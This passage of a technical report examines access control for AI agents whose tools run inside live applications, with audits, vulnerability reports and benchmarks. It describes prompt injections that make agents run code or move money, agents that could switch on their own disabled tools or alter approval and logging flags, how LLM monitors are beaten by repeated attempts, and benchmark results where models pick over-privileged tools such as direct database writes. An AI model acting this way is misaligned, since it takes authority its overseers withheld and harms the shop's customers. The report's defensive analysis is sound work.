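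Hardy's solution is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The capability both identifies the file and authorises the write, so the compiler can't accidentally use its own licence on the user's behalf. In the shop, the code that opens a support request could give the tool an object that can update only customer 1182. The tool would no longer need an `id` argument, so the model couldn't supply the wrong one.

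This doesn't transfer perfectly to agents, because a model produces only text. If the staff member is helping two customers in one conversation, the model has to output a label for one of them, and that label is a name, not a capability. The agent program can look up the label in a table of the capabilities it issued for the conversation. The model could still pick the wrong one of the two customers or enter the wrong address for customer 1182, but it couldn't reach the other 49,998 customers.

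### Checking the name, the arguments or the effects

Developers can check a tool call at three points, and each check stops a different set of errors.

| What the check examines | A bad call it can stop | Bad calls it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | A call to a tool this agent never needs | Any misuse of a tool it does need |
| The arguments | `set_flag` on a flag outside the permitted three | A mix-up between permitted flags, a harmful series of calls, or side effects that the arguments don't mention |
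| The effects | An update that changes 50,000 rows instead of one | Effects that nobody measures, or a wrong value in the right row |

An argument check should list what is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a fail-safe default, because a mistake in such a list tends to block something useful, which people notice quickly. If the developer later adds a 41st flag to the shop, a list of three permitted flags excludes it, whereas a list of 37 forbidden flags would let it through.

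Even a good list of permitted calls can allow a harmful combination. Suppose `card_payments`, `gift_cards` and `bank_transfer` are the shop's only payment methods. Switching off any one of them when it fails is reasonable, but three permitted calls in a row would leave the shop unable to take money. To prevent this, the check would have to read the current flags as well as the arguments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) makes a similar argument about agents spread across a company, whose permissions can look harmless individually but be dangerous together. The paper offers a formal theory and a worked example but no experiment. Its "blast radius" is a distance between two actions in the company's hierarchy, so it doesn't measure how much damage a particular call causes.

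An effect check can catch bugs in the handler. In the earlier example, a customer number of 0 made the handler skip its condition and update every row. The call had a permitted name and valid arguments, but a program that counts the changed rows before the commit can roll the update back. This works only if a change can be checked before it takes effect, which a database transaction allows but a flag in memory doesn't, because setting the flag takes effect immediately.

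None of these checks can determine whether a permitted change is sensible, so a developer might ask a second language model to judge each call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a weak foundation for security. If a probabilistic monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. A hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a deliberate attacker could do better by searching for inputs that work. A second model may still be worth having for ordinary mistakes, where nobody is searching for its errors, but it can't meet Anderson's requirement for complete testing.

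### Flags that control the agent's own tools

So far, the list of tools has been fixed, but in some systems feature flags determine which tools exist. Microsoft's *Discoverable* (2026) describes an MCP server, developed with the drug company Novo Nordisk, that reads a flag for each tool at startup and offers only the enabled tools. The article describes no tool that can write those flags, but an application could easily combine flags like these with a tool like `set_flag` that can change them.

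Suppose the shop adds a tool called `issue_refund` but keeps it off with a flag named `agent_refunds` until the finance team approves it. If `set_flag` accepts all 40 flags, the agent can enable its own refund tool. Even without an attacker, a customer might complain about a missing refund, and the model might set the flag because its name looks relevant. The check on `issue_refund` then finds that the flag is `true` and allows the call.

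The agent has tampered with the check using only valid arguments. It can in the same way change a flag that controls whether a staff member must approve each call or whether the program logs it.

The agent's authority includes any permission it can grant itself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. If he has no access now, the answer depends on whether he can change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on.

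For an agent with fixed tools, this is a manageable calculation:

1. List the tools that the agent can call now.
2. Work out every change that repeated calls to them can cause.
3. If any of those changes enables another tool, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The list can't grow forever, because the shop has a finite number of tools. For systems in general, though, Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that it is difficult to decide whether someone can acquire a right through permitted steps unless the system restricts those steps. Narrow arguments and a short list of tools are useful restrictions. If `set_flag` accepts only the three payment flags, for example, the calculation ends after one round and the refund tool stays off.

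If a server reads flags only at startup, as Microsoft's does, a flag that the agent changes in a shared service still takes effect at the next restart. A tool can also be enabled by default, as a file-upload tool is in one of Microsoft's examples when no configuration mentions it. If the shop copied that default for `issue_refund`, an outage of its flag service could enable refunds, because OpenFeature returns the default value when a provider fails.

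### When the tool runs code that the model wrote

A tool that runs code written by the model removes the protection of letting the model supply only arguments. If the shop runs the model's Python code in its own process, that code has the same authority as the code the shop's developers wrote. It can change all 40 flags, use any database session, open any file available to the shop's operating-system account, and read any password in memory.

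The permission checks are also objects in the process's memory. The model's code can add a name to `ALLOWED` or replace another tool's handler, and the replacement remains after the call ends. It can also alter the log. Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about relying on records of a break-in, because a clever attacker can undo them.

Scanning the code for forbidden names before running it can catch honest errors, but a program can reach the same object in many ways, and the developer would have to anticipate all of them. Making Hardy's compiler reject certain file names has the same weakness. Saltzer and Schroeder call features like the scan mistake prevention and exclude them from their definition of protection because they don't stop a determined user.

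Checks outside the process still work. If the database doesn't allow the `scott` account to delete tables, the model's code can't use that account to delete them. The `execute_sql` tool, which runs the model's queries in the database, is therefore less dangerous than a tool that runs the model's Python inside the shop's process. Its queries can do only what the database account allows, and they can't reach the shop's flags and handlers unless those are in the database too. But these outside checks apply to the whole process, so the shop can't use them to deny the agent's code a permission that the checkout needs, because both use the same account.

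### What a programming language would have to guarantee

A programming language could in principle provide a boundary inside the process. In the object-capability approach, a reference to an object is itself the capability. Code that has a reference to customer 1182's object can use it, and code without one has no way to get it. For this to work, the language must guarantee the following:

- Code can't forge a reference, for instance by turning a number into a memory address.
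- Code can use an object only through the methods it offers, and can't read or change its internal data.
- Code gets a reference only by creating the object or receiving it from code that already has it. Global variables and imports must not provide power over anything outside the code.

Mainstream languages don't guarantee all of this. C and C++ let programs turn numbers into addresses. Python lets code inspect other functions, including their closures' variables, so the session inside `update_customer` isn't hidden from other code in the process. It also lets any module import the functions that open files. JavaScript hides a closure's variables, but code in the same environment normally shares global objects and can change built-in functions that other code relies on. In Java, any class can ordinarily use the standard library to open a file without receiving an object that represents permission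 to open it.

In Python, a narrowed handle (an object that exposes only selected powers of another object) can limit what a flawed fixed handler does, but it can't contain code that the model wrote. Few developers use languages designed for object capabilities, such as E and Joe-E.

Miller's thesis treats access control and concurrency control as parts of one problem, because separately written programs can interfere with each other even when they are supposed to cooperate. The two `update_customer` calls that shared a session interfered in this way. Giving each call its own session prevents the interference and also removes a power the call doesn't need.

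The more recent *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tries to bring these guarantees to Scala 3, a language that companies already use. Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking, in which the type of a piece of code records which capabilities it captures, meaning which ones it keeps a reference to. These determine what side effects the code can have. If the shop were written in Scala, its tool could accept only code that captures nothing except customer 1182's object. A program that also captured the database session would fail to compile, so it would never run.

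This improves on a check like `ALLOWED` because the compiler checks the model's code before it can change anything. Computer-checked proofs show that the underlying type system is sound. The paper's safe mode is supposed to guarantee capability safety and "local purity", which lets a developer require that part of a program has no side effects. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, a further argument "would establish" that the mode has these properties, so the existing proofs don't yet cover them. Type checking also can't determine whether an address is correct.

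### Least privilege when nobody knows the task in advance

An important objection is that least privilege has no clear meaning for an agent. Under this principle, developers grant only the permissions a job requires, but an agent receives its job as a natural-language instruction after the developers have finished their work.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The program could clear the conversation and work out a new policy, but the agent would lose useful context. If the program keeps the conversation, text from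 the issue, which a stranger may have written, could influence the new policy.

The objection is correct about the exact minimum, but developers can rule out many changes without knowing it. No plausible support request requires the agent to change all 40 flags or replace the flag provider. Suppose each request concerns the flag for one of the three payment methods. A developer who doesn't know which one can permit changes to all three flags, which reduces the reachable configurations from about 1.1 trillion to 8. Knowing the exact task would only reduce them from 8 to 2.

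The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents. If a coding agent may have to edit any file in a project, a developer who grants every permission it might need grants nearly all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder thought a violation of their principles should prompt a careful review of the design, since they didn't consider the principles absolute rules. That advice still makes sense when nobody can specify the minimum permissions an agent needs.

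The shop can also narrow the agent's authority once a conversation starts, using information that doesn't pass through the model. When a staff member opens customer 1182's request, the shop's ordinary code already has the customer's number and can limit `update_customer` to that row. If the model chose the row after reading the customer's message, the customer could influence which row the agent was allowed to change.

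## Inspecting shipped software: documentation, code audits and vulnerability reports

To find out whether real developers give models the kind of access described in the invented shop, researchers can read the documentation of agent toolkits, the source code of published tools, and the reports that companies write after repairing a flaw. These sources can establish exposure, meaning what a model could see or change if it made a bad call, but not how often models make bad calls or how often harm follows, because that requires observing agents at work.

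### Four systems in order of exposure

At least four documented systems run handlers inside a live application or web page. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to agents in a visitor's browser. Chrome's page-defined tools let a site's developers show the page's internal state to their coding agents. Anthropic's Agent SDK puts handlers inside any kind of application, and the sketch of the shop's tools follows its style. Tidewave runs model-written code inside a live web application.

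| System | What the model can reach | Who sets the limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP | Functions a website offers, in one visitor's page | The website's developer | The browser controls which other sites can use a tool. Hints about risk work only if the agent or browser acts on them |
| Chrome's page-defined tools | Any state in the page, and server data open to the current login | The website's developer | The browser keeps each tool in its page. Only the site's server can keep database access read-only |
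| Agent SDK | Any object in the application's process, through the handler | The application's developer | The toolkit can stop a call before the handler runs, but can't limit the handler afterwards |
| Tidewave | Everything in the application's process | The developer chooses where it runs, but nobody limits the code | Tidewave rejects requests from other machines by default, and its Rails version raises an error in most production settings |

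The order follows each system's own examples and defaults, but a particular tool can depart from it. For example, a WebMCP tool that transfers money could do more harm than Tidewave in a hobby project.

### Tools in a web page

With WebMCP, short for Web Model Context Protocol, a page registers a JavaScript function as a tool and an agent in the browser can call it. The feature is still experimental, and websites have to sign up for a trial to use it. In its security guidance, Google (2026) recommends three hints that a developer can attach to a tool:

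- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't change anything.
- `consequentialHint` marks a significant or irreversible action, such as booking travel, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.
- `untrustedContentHint` marks results that contain text from users or other outside sources.

Each hint works only if the website's developer sets it correctly and the agent or browser acts on it. If the developer of a payment tool forgets `consequentialHint`, the tool still transfers money, but the agent or browser is less likely to ask the customer first. `untrustedContentHint` is even weaker, because the model reads the marked text in the same sequence of tokens as the user's instructions. Google acknowledges that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model.

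By default, WebMCP also prevents other websites from seeing or calling a page's tools, even if they are embedded in the page. The developer can list exceptions in the `exposedTo` option. But this restriction doesn't limit which calls an agent makes on a permitted site. If an agent reads a hostile review on the shop's product page, the restriction won't block tool calls that the review prompts it to make.

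The page-defined tools in Chrome serve a different user, a developer debugging her own site. When the browser's developer tools send an event, her page responds with a list of functions that her coding agent can call. The examples from Chrome for Developers differ widely in how much data they expose. `getFeatureFlags` takes no arguments and returns only the values its author chose. `getGlobalState` accepts an optional path such as `cart.items`, and without one it gives the model the page's entire state, including any login token stored there. The path's stated purpose is to save tokens, and it doesn't limit access.

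The third example, `queryDatabaseTable`, reads from the site's database. It takes a table name and a number of rows, which defaults to 5. The schema doesn't limit which tables the agent can query or how many rows it can request. The handler sends the request to a debugging address on the site's server, and the browser's current login authorises it. The agent therefore doesn't need the database password, which Chrome for Developers presents as a security benefit, but it can still use the login. If the developer has logged in as an administrator, the server receives an administrator's request, and the agent becomes a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

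Chrome for Developers calls for a "safe" debugging address that only reads data, but the site's developer has to build it, and neither the browser nor the tool checks that she did. The browser does restrict these tools to the page that defines them, and they disappear when it reloads.

### The Agent SDK's permission options

Mintlify's guide to the Agent SDK, which advertises direct access to application state, recommends separate servers only for connecting to existing services or using languages other than Python, and doesn't mention security as a reason to choose one.

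The toolkit's controls apply when the model requests a call, and they don't restrict what the handler does once it runs. They treat whether the model can see a tool separately from whether a call to it needs approval. The model can see a custom tool once the developer connects the tool's server to the agent. The `allowedTools` option approves calls to listed tools in advance. If `set_flag` isn't on the list, the model can still see and request it, and the application's other permission settings determine whether the call runs.

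Anthropic's current documentation treats the list as advance approval, but Mintlify's guide tells developers to use it to control which tools the model can access, "preventing unauthorized tool usage". A developer who relied on the guide might connect a dangerous tool, leave it off the list and wrongly believe that the model couldn't call it.

The list also accepts wildcards. If the shop's server is named `shop`, the entry `mcp__shop__*` approves every tool on it. This is convenient when the server has two tools that only look things up. But if a colleague later adds `issue_refund`, the entry approves that too, although nobody has edited the list. Listing tools by name keeps the fail-safe default, because a new tool isn't pre-approved until someone adds it.

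For tools that need a person's approval, Anthropic offers a policy called `always_ask`. With this policy, `allowedTools` no longer approves the tool's calls, so they can reach a function in the application that might show the call to a staff member and wait for her answer. It is a useful control, but there are several ways to end up without it:

- Only the TypeScript version of the toolkit has it, so the shop's Python tools can't use it.
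- The developer has to add the policy to the object that the toolkit returns when it creates the server. The function that creates the server takes an option with the same name, `tools`, but the policy doesn't belong there.
- In two of the toolkit's permission modes, an automatic classifier can approve some of these calls in place of the application's function. To prevent this, the developer has to set `destructiveHint` to true on the tool.

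`destructiveHint` is one of MCP's annotations, optional fields that describe how a tool behaves. Anthropic warns that annotations are "metadata, not enforcement", since the handler of a tool marked as read-only can still write to disk. Yet in the case above, the toolkit uses the hint to determine whether a person sees the call. It doesn't verify that the hint matches the handler, so a wrong hint can remove a check that the developer thought she had added.

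*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains that MCP treats a tool without annotations as destructive. Anthropic's toolkit does the opposite for `always_ask` calls, treating a missing `destructiveHint` as false. A developer who knows the standard could reasonably omit the field, expecting the toolkit to treat the tool as destructive when it will not.

*When Neither Side Confirms* identifies two points at which software can ask a person to confirm a tool call. The program that runs the model can ask before it forwards the call, or the tool server can send a question back through that program. If the program doesn't support such questions, the server must proceed or refuse without an answer, and the standard doesn't specify which. With in-process tools, both points are in the same application and usually belong to the same team, so developers can easily write each half of the code on the assumption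 that the other half asks.

The decision also has to come from outside the model. If the shop added a `confirmed` argument to `set_flag`, the model could set it to `true` itself, so the argument would provide no protection.

### What hints on real tools contain

A developer might still rely on hints and have the agent ask for approval whenever a tool is marked as destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives some idea of how well that would work. It collected the hints of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in a July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry, without calling any of the tools.

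About 66% of the tools included `destructiveHint`, but most of those were also marked read-only, and the standard gives the field no meaning for read-only tools. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and only 3.1% were marked as destructive. The share of tools that combined `destructiveHint` with a read-only label was 52.8%, but it falls to 26.0% when one publisher is excluded.

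*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a smaller study, found far fewer annotations. Only 325 of its 1,856 tools (about 18%) had any, and only 7% of the tools' descriptions included security information. The two samples differ, and a field present in the larger one may hold a value nobody chose. In both samples, a program that relied on these hints would get little useful information.

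A tool's description can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises application builders not to trust a tool's metadata by default. The same team usually writes an in-process tool's description and its handler, so an outdated description is a bigger concern than deliberate deception. For example, developers might write `update_customer` to correct addresses, then later make it write to a cache and send a notification email without updating its description.

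### Tidewave and code in the running application

Tidewave is a set of development tools for Phoenix and Rails, web frameworks for the languages Elixir and Ruby. Its `project_eval` tool executes model-written code inside the developer's running application. A second tool runs any SQL query on the application's database.

Dashbit's *The path to Tidewave* explains why the company put a tool server inside the application. Most coding agents treat a program as text, but its logs, open connections and exceptions exist only while it runs. Developers investigate these at an interactive prompt that runs each line they enter, and Dashbit wanted agents to have one too. An agent can then check which background jobs are running, or call a function to see what it returns. There is a good argument for letting agents evaluate code in this setting, because no fixed set of tools could cover everything a developer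 might want to inspect.

Tidewave's designers restricted where the code can run instead of what it can do. In the installation instructions for Phoenix, Tidewave is a development dependency that the application loads only in development mode. These restrictions are lines in the developer's own project, so they hold only as long as nobody removes them. The Rails version itself checks for code reloading, which lets a running program pick up edited files without a restart. It raises an error if code reloading is off, as it typically is in production. A test server with code reloading on and a copy of the customer table would still pass this check.

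Both versions accept requests only from the same machine by default. The Phoenix version can also check the web address a request came from against a list of permitted ones. But if the application has a content security policy, which limits what a page's scripts may do and which sites may embed the page, Tidewave loosens it by letting the page run text as code and removing the restriction on embedding. These changes are tolerable on a developer's laptop and apply only where the application loads Tidewave.

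An agent running in development can still change things beyond the developer's machine. Dashbit suggests that a developer who wants her agent to work with GitHub can have it call her project's own GitHub client through Tidewave instead of connecting a separate tool server. The code would run on her laptop but change data on GitHub, using whatever credentials the project holds. If the shop's development settings contained a key for the live flag service, one line of evaluated code could switch off card payments for every customer.

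### An audit of one agent's source code

Documentation describes what a developer intended, so finding out what the code does requires reading it. In June 2026, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* examined the code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can use the command line, files, the browser and stored passwords. OpenClaw has the same structural problem as in-process tools, although it isn't a web application with tools inside. The parts that read the model's output, choose a tool and check permissions all run with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them.

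The audit began with the 602 security advisories, or public notices of flaws, that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers discarded 130 because they couldn't find the code change that repaired the flaw, and 26 because the repair didn't change any JavaScript or TypeScript code, which left 446. An appendix counts only 365 advisories with a usable link to a repair, which doesn't fit this total, so the exact sample is a little uncertain. The researchers read the 229 advisories from before April, wrote rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the rules on the 217 later ones.

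| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | Later flaws found with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules did badly because they target ordinary web applications, which don't build prompts or pass a model's output to tools. The improvement from the new rules is harder to interpret because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the repair later changed, even a line unrelated to the flaw. The test also contained no sound code, so a rule that flagged every file would have scored 100%.

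The researchers checked the rules on current code. Across OpenClaw's 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings in production code. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each scanner and judged 3 of each 25 (12%) to be correct. Applying that 12% to all 7,229 findings would not give a reliable estimate of OpenClaw's undiscovered flaws, because the researchers spread the sample across the rules, and the rules that produced the most findings had no correct ones in the sample. The reviewer also counted a finding as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, whether or not an attacker could use it.

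The largest group of advisories, 77 of the 446, involved code that let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 involved file paths that led outside the permitted directory, and 30 involved text that ended up in a system command. Reviewers rated 12 of the flaws critical and 134 high severity. Most of these errors are familiar from other software, but here the faulty code could use the command line and stored passwords.

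Incomplete lists of forbidden items were among the hardest flaws to detect. Even with the new rules, Semgrep found 6 of the 16 and CodeQL found 8. A scanner can't distinguish an incomplete list from a complete one without independent information about what belongs there. Similarly, a scan of the shop could show that `set_flag` has no check at all, but not whether `card_payments` should be among the three permitted flags.

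OpenClaw is also a single project. A project accumulates advisories when many people examine it and its maintainers publish the findings, so OpenClaw's 602 advisories don't mean that it is worse than an agent with five.

### Counting sensitive calls in MCP servers

An earlier study covered more programs in less depth. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the code of 2,562 MCP applications from MCP Market, a public directory. Their program searched the code, without running it, for calls to functions that use four kinds of resources.

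| Resource | Servers with at least one such call | Share of 2,562 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% | Opening a connection, looking up an address |
| System | 1,237 | 48% | Running a command, starting a process |
| File | 613 | 24% | Opening, reading or writing a file |
| Memory | 25 | 1% | Allocating memory, loading a compiled library |

These calls aren't flaws in themselves. A weather tool has to use the network, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether a model could misuse most of the calls they counted. The figures show that many MCP servers contain code that can start other programs, which supports the paper's argument for restricting these servers. The 1% figure for memory covers low-level operations that Python programs rarely need, so it doesn't show how many servers access live data in memory. The shop's `set_flag` handler, for example, changes a live object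 with a single method call but wouldn't count in any of the four categories.

Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers are more aggressive, but their table seems to count servers, not calls. It lists 1,837 calls in projects with at most 10 GitHub stars and far fewer in popular projects, yet its totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications in the study. The 1,837 would then show only that most servers in the directory have few stars.

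Calculating the share within each row gives the opposite result. System calls appear in 834 of the 1,837 least popular servers (45%), but in 43 of the 47 servers with 1,001 to 10,000 stars (91%). Popular projects are probably larger and therefore more likely to contain any given call, so the higher share doesn't mean they are more dangerous. But the table gives developers no reason to trust a server because it is popular.

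Later audits have covered more servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) mentions one of 67,057 registry entries and another of 7,973 servers on the public internet. The main difficulty for in-process tools remains, because these audits start from servers that someone has listed in a directory or connected to a network. The shop's two tools are in neither place. Their code is in the company's private repository, and nobody outside the company would know they exist. We therefore can't learn from public audits how many applications have given a handler a database session or a flag object.

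### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

A vulnerability report covers fewer programs than an audit but traces one flaw from the model's argument to its effect. In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws it had found and fixed in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for adding models and agents to applications.

The first was in a search tool that looks through records in the application's memory. Microsoft's example is an agent that finds hotels, where the model supplies only the name of a city. To select the matching hotels, the framework inserted that name into a line of Python and ran the line in the host process. A hostile prompt could get the model to supply a "city" that contained code, and the application would run it. The schema did not block this, because code is still valid text.

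Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this danger. Before running the line, the framework checked that it was a single expression of the expected type, searched it for dangerous names on a blocklist, and withheld Python's built-in functions from it. Microsoft's researchers gained the same capabilities through names that weren't on the list. Many OpenClaw advisories describe similar failures of incomplete blocklists. The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, relies mainly on allowlists. An expression may now contain only safe constructs such as comparisons and arithmetic, call only approved functions, and refer by name only to the record it is examining. A blocklist of attributes remains as an extra layer.

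The hotel search looked like a fixed tool, but it ran the model's text as code. A developer using Semantic Kernel couldn't have discovered this from the schema, and she hadn't written the code that ran the text. To know whether a tool is fixed, she would have to follow each argument through every library that receives it. The safest handler treats the argument only as data. To find hotels in a city, for example, it can compare each record's city with the model's text.

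The flaw was serious because the injected code ran in the application's process, with all the application's authority. The same mistake would have exposed much less if the code had run in a separate process that could only read a list of hotels.

The second flaw involved a Semantic Kernel plugin that runs the model's Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own files. Helper functions in the application move files in and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version of the framework, someone had accidentally marked the download helper with the attribute that turns a function into a tool. This exposed the helper to the model, including the argument that sets where on the host machine to save the file.

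Nothing checked that location, so a model under the influence of a hostile prompt could create a file inside the sandbox and save it where the host's operating system would later run it. The sandbox worked as designed, but the application had given the model a way around it. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions also accepted any path on the host, so it could copy private files into the sandbox.

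Microsoft removed the attribute in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, so the model no longer receives the download helper as a tool. Developers can still call it from their own code, and a new check confines downloads to permitted directories. A similar protection for uploads applies only if the developer turns it on.

Registering a function as a tool is therefore an access decision, although it may look like a minor annotation. The helper function's code stayed the same when someone marked it, but, as with Tymshare's compiler, the change in circumstances made it dangerous. In the shop's Python sketch, the `@tool` line above each function has the same effect, and a developer could add one by mistake while copying code from another file. If the shop also approved tools with a wildcard, calls to that tool would run without further approval. A developer working out an agent's authority should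 start from the list of tools that the running program sends to the model, because her own list would leave out any tool registered by mistake.

Microsoft demonstrated the first flaw on a test agent it had built. It doesn't report attacks on anyone else, but it notes that upgrading doesn't show whether an application was attacked earlier, so it gives customers searches to run on their own logs. Semantic Kernel has over 27,000 stars on GitHub, but we can't tell from that how many applications used the vulnerable search tool with its default settings. The two flaws are good evidence of how an argument supplied by a model can gain an application's authority, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

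### Local tools and the browser

Microsoft promised further reports on other frameworks, and in June it described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping agents on a developer's own machine (Microsoft, 2026). AutoGen Studio could start tool servers on request, so it could run programs. It accepted requests from pages on the same machine, skipped the login check for them, and didn't restrict which programs they could run. If the developer also had a web-browsing agent on that machine, a hostile page that the agent opened could send such a request.

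Microsoft says this code never reached a published package, so it affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from source during a limited period. The fix applies the normal login check and no longer lets the connection request directly specify which program to run. According to Claroty's podcast, two Check Point researchers found about a dozen flaws across six agent frameworks.

Each of AutoGen Studio's shortcuts was reasonable for a prototype. For years, developers could assume that a request from their own machine came from themselves. A browsing agent weakens that assumption because it runs on the developer's machine but opens pages that strangers wrote. Microsoft recommends requiring a login even for local services and running the browsing agent under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine.

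The advice also applies to Tidewave, because it too trusts the local machine by default. The AutoGen Studio report doesn't show that Tidewave has a similar flaw, and Tidewave's list of permitted web addresses is meant to block requests from unknown pages. But if a page got past that check, it could use `project_eval` to run code inside the application without exploiting another flaw.

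## Controlled experiments: how often agents make wrong or unauthorised changes

Researchers measure how often agents make wrong or unauthorised changes by building a simulated application, giving an agent tasks in it, and checking the application's data after each run.

### Injected instructions in AgentDojo

Some of these simulations have the same structure as the shop's in-process tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four: an office suite, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each stores its state in Python objects that tools can change in place. The office suite, for example, consists of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The tools are Python functions. The program passes each tool the object it needs, much as `update_customer` receives its session, and the model supplies the other arguments.

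AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 test cases. The attacker's instruction is in text that the agent reads while it works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the instruction appears inside realistic content, such as the body of an email.

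After each run, one function compares the state before and after to check whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker reached his goal. Both are ordinary code, because an injection that fools the agent could also fool a language model acting as the judge.

OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the injected message addressed both the model and the user by name. Its results varied widely between applications. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workspace, where the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read, but never for a travel goal that required two unrelated malicious actions. Less capable models tended to have lower attack rates, partly because they often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that a model resists attacks.

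These figures describe models from 2024, so they are poor estimates for current ones. Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes outside instructions that help with the user's request. This is closer to the shop's situation, where the agent is supposed to act on some outside instructions, such as a customer's message that says "please use my new address".

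### Honest mistakes in τ-bench

Agents also make wrong changes when nobody attacks them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with customer service for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all stored in Python dictionaries that the program passes to each tool. One tool, `modify_user_address`, does nearly the same job as `update_customer`.

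Each of the 115 retail tasks has only one correct outcome. At the end of the conversation, the test compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any information she needed. If the agent changes customer 1128's address instead of customer 1182's, both rows are wrong and the agent fails.

The comparison can't show that a change was authorised, though. The shop's policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation before it returns an item, but an agent that doesn't ask can still produce the correct database and pass.

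GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined one run of each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty runs failed, 4 of them because of faulty instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent supplied a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it made the wrong decision, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted the address corrected on all her orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

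GPT-4o also averaged 0.46 calls per task with a nonexistent identifier. In τ-bench, such a call returns an error and does no damage. A handler with weaker checks might act on it, as the shop's faulty handler did with customer number 0.

The tools' code enforces some of the shop's rules, but others appear only in a policy document that the model reads. Removing the document lowered GPT-4o's retail score by just 4.4 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied mostly on common sense. An instruction to an agent such as "never switch off more than one payment method" may therefore have less effect than its developer expects.

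Later benchmarks extend the design. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the simulated customer can also call tools, just as a real customer might change her phone's settings during a support call. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces a version with up to 1,000 tasks in 10 domains that still requires the database to match the correct one exactly. The paper also lists AppWorld, in which the agent writes programs that operate nine apps. AppWorld's tests check for both requested and unintended changes, so it is a better model for tools that run code.

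### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

More recent results address the narrower question of whether agents use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools use the normal personnel system, with its validation and audit log, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database.

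The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, in which it can retry the tool, try another or give up. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying every standard tool. Six of the 11 models did so in over 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

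Most of GPT-5.2's errors came after a standard tool had failed. In 5 scenarios it started with a powerful tool, in 13 it switched to one after one standard tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce these errors. In one small Qwen model, the training lowered the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate at which the model chose powerful tools unnecessarily rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

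Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. The table shows the results for five of them when given no special instructions about privilege.

| Model | Powerful tool on the first call | Powerful tool before trying every standard one | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
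|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

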